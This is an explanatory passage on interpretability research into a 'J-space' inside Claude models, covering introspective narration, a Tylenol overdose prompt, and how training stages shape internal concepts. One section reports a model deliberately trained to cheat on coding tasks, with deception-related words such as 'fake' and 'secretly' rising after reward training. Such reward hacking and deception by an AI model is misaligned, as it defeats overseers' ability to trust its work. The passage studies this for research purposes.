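In the J-space experiments, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness. "Thinking" was among the lens's top ten words at 58% of the positions and layers they checked. Removing the most active J-space directions left the writing fluent but made it much more mechanical, and did the same to the model's descriptions of what other people were feeling. This is some evidence that the vivid language depends on a general part of the model and isn't a sign of a process that keeps a self in existence.

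### Separating prediction, reward, text and design

A finished language model has learned from prediction and from reward, its data came mostly from people, and engineers designed its layers. Any of these could explain the internal organisation observed in it. Comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training can separate some of their effects.

Gurnee and colleagues gave two versions of Claude a message from someone who said their pain had gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the version trained only on prediction was reading the message, the lens detected "pain", "now" and "feels". In the finished version, it detected "unsafe" and "dangerous". Later training had changed what entered the J-space. That training usually mixes reward with examples of good answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward.

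The researchers also studied four stages of a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They counted words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the J-space at the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests.

| Stage of training | Words related to deception |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before any training about cheating | Almost none |
| After learning to predict documents that describe ways to cheat | Many |
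| After reward training on coding tasks | More |
| After safety training | Fewer, but still present |

Training to predict text was enough to put these concepts into the J-space, and training with reward then strengthened them. This separates the effects of prediction and reward more clearly than is possible in most studies of large models, but it covers only one model, which was deliberately misaligned.

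The effect of human text is harder to isolate. People write a lot about consciousness, and many stories feature AI systems that discuss their own nature, so a model might produce such conversations by continuing familiar material. Running the same experiment on the version trained only to predict text would show whether later training is necessary, but not whether human writing is necessary, because that version learned from the same writing. The small transformers formed detailed belief states from random processes, so some internal structure doesn't need human text, but nobody would expect those models to discuss consciousness.

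The design of a transformer may also encourage a workspace. All its layers work on the same list of numbers for each token, so the design provides a shared channel, but training still has to fill it with concepts that many operations can use. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space consists of words because the model can only produce words. They predict that a language model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace.
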